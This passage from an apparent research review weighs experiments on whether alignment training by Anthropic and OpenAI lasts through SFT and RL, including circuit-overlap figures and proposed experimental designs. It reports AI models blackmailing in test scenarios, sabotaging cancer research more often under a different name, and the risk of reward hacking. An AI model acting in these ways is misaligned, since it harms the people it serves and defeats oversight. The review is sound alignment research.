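These percentages should be compared with chance, because each set covers about half of all the heads. A random set as large as the RL model's (296 heads) would include about 51% of the original heads, and one as large as the SFT model's (265 heads) would include about 46%. The RL model's overlap is 17 points above chance and the SFT model's is only 6. This strengthens the contrast between them, but an overlap so close to chance is suspiciously low for a model that still performs the task. Running the search twice on the unchanged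 model would show how much of the difference comes from the search method.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started RL from the model they had already trained with SFT. The RL model ended up with more of the original circuit than the SFT model, so at least some of the loss during SFT was reversible. The researchers suggest that continued RL may restore circuits, and in one run the share of original heads rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second pass. Crediting RL with the recovery would require a comparison arm that received more SFT instead.

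Rojas Nunez and colleagues report one result in which the RL model forgot less even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. This does not necessarily contradict *RL's Razor*, because they measured KL on the tests of older abilities, while *RL's Razor* measured it on the new task. A model can stay close to the original on one set of prompts and move far from it on another. The result does show that a developer cannot use just any KL figure to measure how much a model has forgotten.

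### Claude's constitution and harmlessness RL

Kutasov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that alignment training can last through RL. They prepared four snapshots of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model:

1. SFT on general chat and agentic data, mostly mathematics, programming and other harmless uses.
2. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, then the same SFT as the first snapshot.
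3. Training on those documents, then high-quality SFT on harmlessness.
4. Training on those documents, then high-quality SFT on questions about the model's own values and beliefs.

All four then went through RL in environments aimed at harmlessness. During training, Anthropic tested them on blackmail and similar scenarios, on questions about the constitution, and with an automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The models trained on documents and good SFT data began RL with better results on all three and kept their lead throughout. Anthropic also found that the earlier training interacted positively with RL and produced a better final model.

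The first and second snapshots are the only pair that differs in just the document training, so comparing them measures the retained effect of the documents. That comparison lacks a placebo arm, however, so some of the difference between them might come from the extra training itself. The third and fourth snapshots also had different SFT data, and no snapshot had the high-quality SFT without the documents, so it is unclear how much of their lead the SFT would have produced alone.

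The positive interaction is harder to interpret than the lead itself. Harmlessness RL rewards the kind of conduct that the documents encourage, as in the table of RL steps above. In that situation, a lead can grow for a while and still disappear later as the baseline catches up, and the baseline did improve during this RL. To predict the result of a longer run, one would want the gap in log-odds at each checkpoint and how often each snapshot behaved well in the training environments.

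Anthropic also concludes that Claude 4 blackmailed because gaps in its safety training left it to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. Because alignment kept improving during RL, even in the baseline, Anthropic rejects the idea that the behaviour came from faulty safety rewards or from side effects of other training, such as training for capabilities. The RL run is reasonable evidence about the safety rewards, but it used only harmlessness environments, so it provides little evidence about capability training.

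In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat environments with harmful requests. The tools were of no use for the task, and a user was still present in every conversation. Mixing these environments into RL training made scores on the blackmail-type tests improve slightly but significantly faster. Those tests were not in the training mixture, so the improvement must have been spillover from rewards for other situations, and it was larger when the training prompts looked a little more like the tests.

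### Why OpenAI's documents seemed to do less

In the midtraining experiment described earlier, OpenAI found that after RL, its documents about good AIs had little clear advantage outside the multiple-choice scenarios. The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | Claude's constitution | AIs in general, behaving well or badly |
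| Reward during RL | Harmlessness | Mathematics, programming and reasoning |
| Comparison arms | No documents | No documents, or documents about bad AIs |
| Tests | Blackmail and similar scenarios, the constitution, automated assessment | Multiple choice, chat, agentic tasks |

The content of the documents might matter because Anthropic's documents describe the character that the model is supposed to be. Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence that the connection between the model and this character affects behaviour. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Documents about AIs in general may teach the model how AIs behave without teaching it much about how it should behave itself. The connection was incomplete in Anthropic's models too, which gave different answers about what Claude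 believes and what they themselves believe.

The difference in RL seems at least as important. Harmlessness RL gives the model occasions to behave well and rewards it for doing so, and a model that already behaves better produces more good answers to reinforce. In OpenAI's reasoning tasks, the model had little chance to be rewarded or penalized for blackmail or deception, so changes in those behaviors had to come mostly from spillover. Nearly all the chat scores rose in every arm. When all arms improve for some other reason, the differences between them can shrink even if nothing has removed the effect of the documents.

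OpenAI's results showed the clearest effect on the scenarios closest to the documents, so the distance between tests and documents explains the pattern within those results. Distance explains the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results less well, because Anthropic's blackmail test was also far from its documents and the effect lasted there.

The choice of comparison arm also makes the two results look more opposed than they are. Anthropic compared models trained with and without the documents. OpenAI's good examples also helped when compared with no examples, most relevantly on blackmail. OpenAI's result was disappointing largely because its bad examples helped about as much, and Anthropic had no arm that could have shown the same effect. An Anthropic model trained on stories about scheming AIs might also have kept a lead over the model trained without documents through harmlessness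 RL.

One experiment could separate the main explanations. Researchers would train three copies of one pretrained model, one on the constitution documents, one on OpenAI's documents about good AIs, and one on the same number of tokens of neutral synthetic documents. After identical general SFT, they would put one copy of each model through harmlessness RL and another through reasoning RL of the same length. They would run the same tests on all six copies before, during and after RL, including some tests close to the documents and some far from them.

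If the constitution documents kept their lead under both kinds of RL and the other documents did not, content would be the likely reason. If both sets of documents kept their lead under harmlessness RL but lost it under reasoning RL, the likely reason would be the reward. If the lead lasted in every arm on close tests but faded on distant ones, the test's distance would matter most. With five seeds per arm, this would take 30 RL runs, or fewer if researchers started with a small model.

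Anthropic could learn a good deal from two more runs that put its first and second snapshots through RL on programming and mathematics alone. The developer in the blackmail example needs that result more than the published one, because its later stage rewards only code that passes tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.
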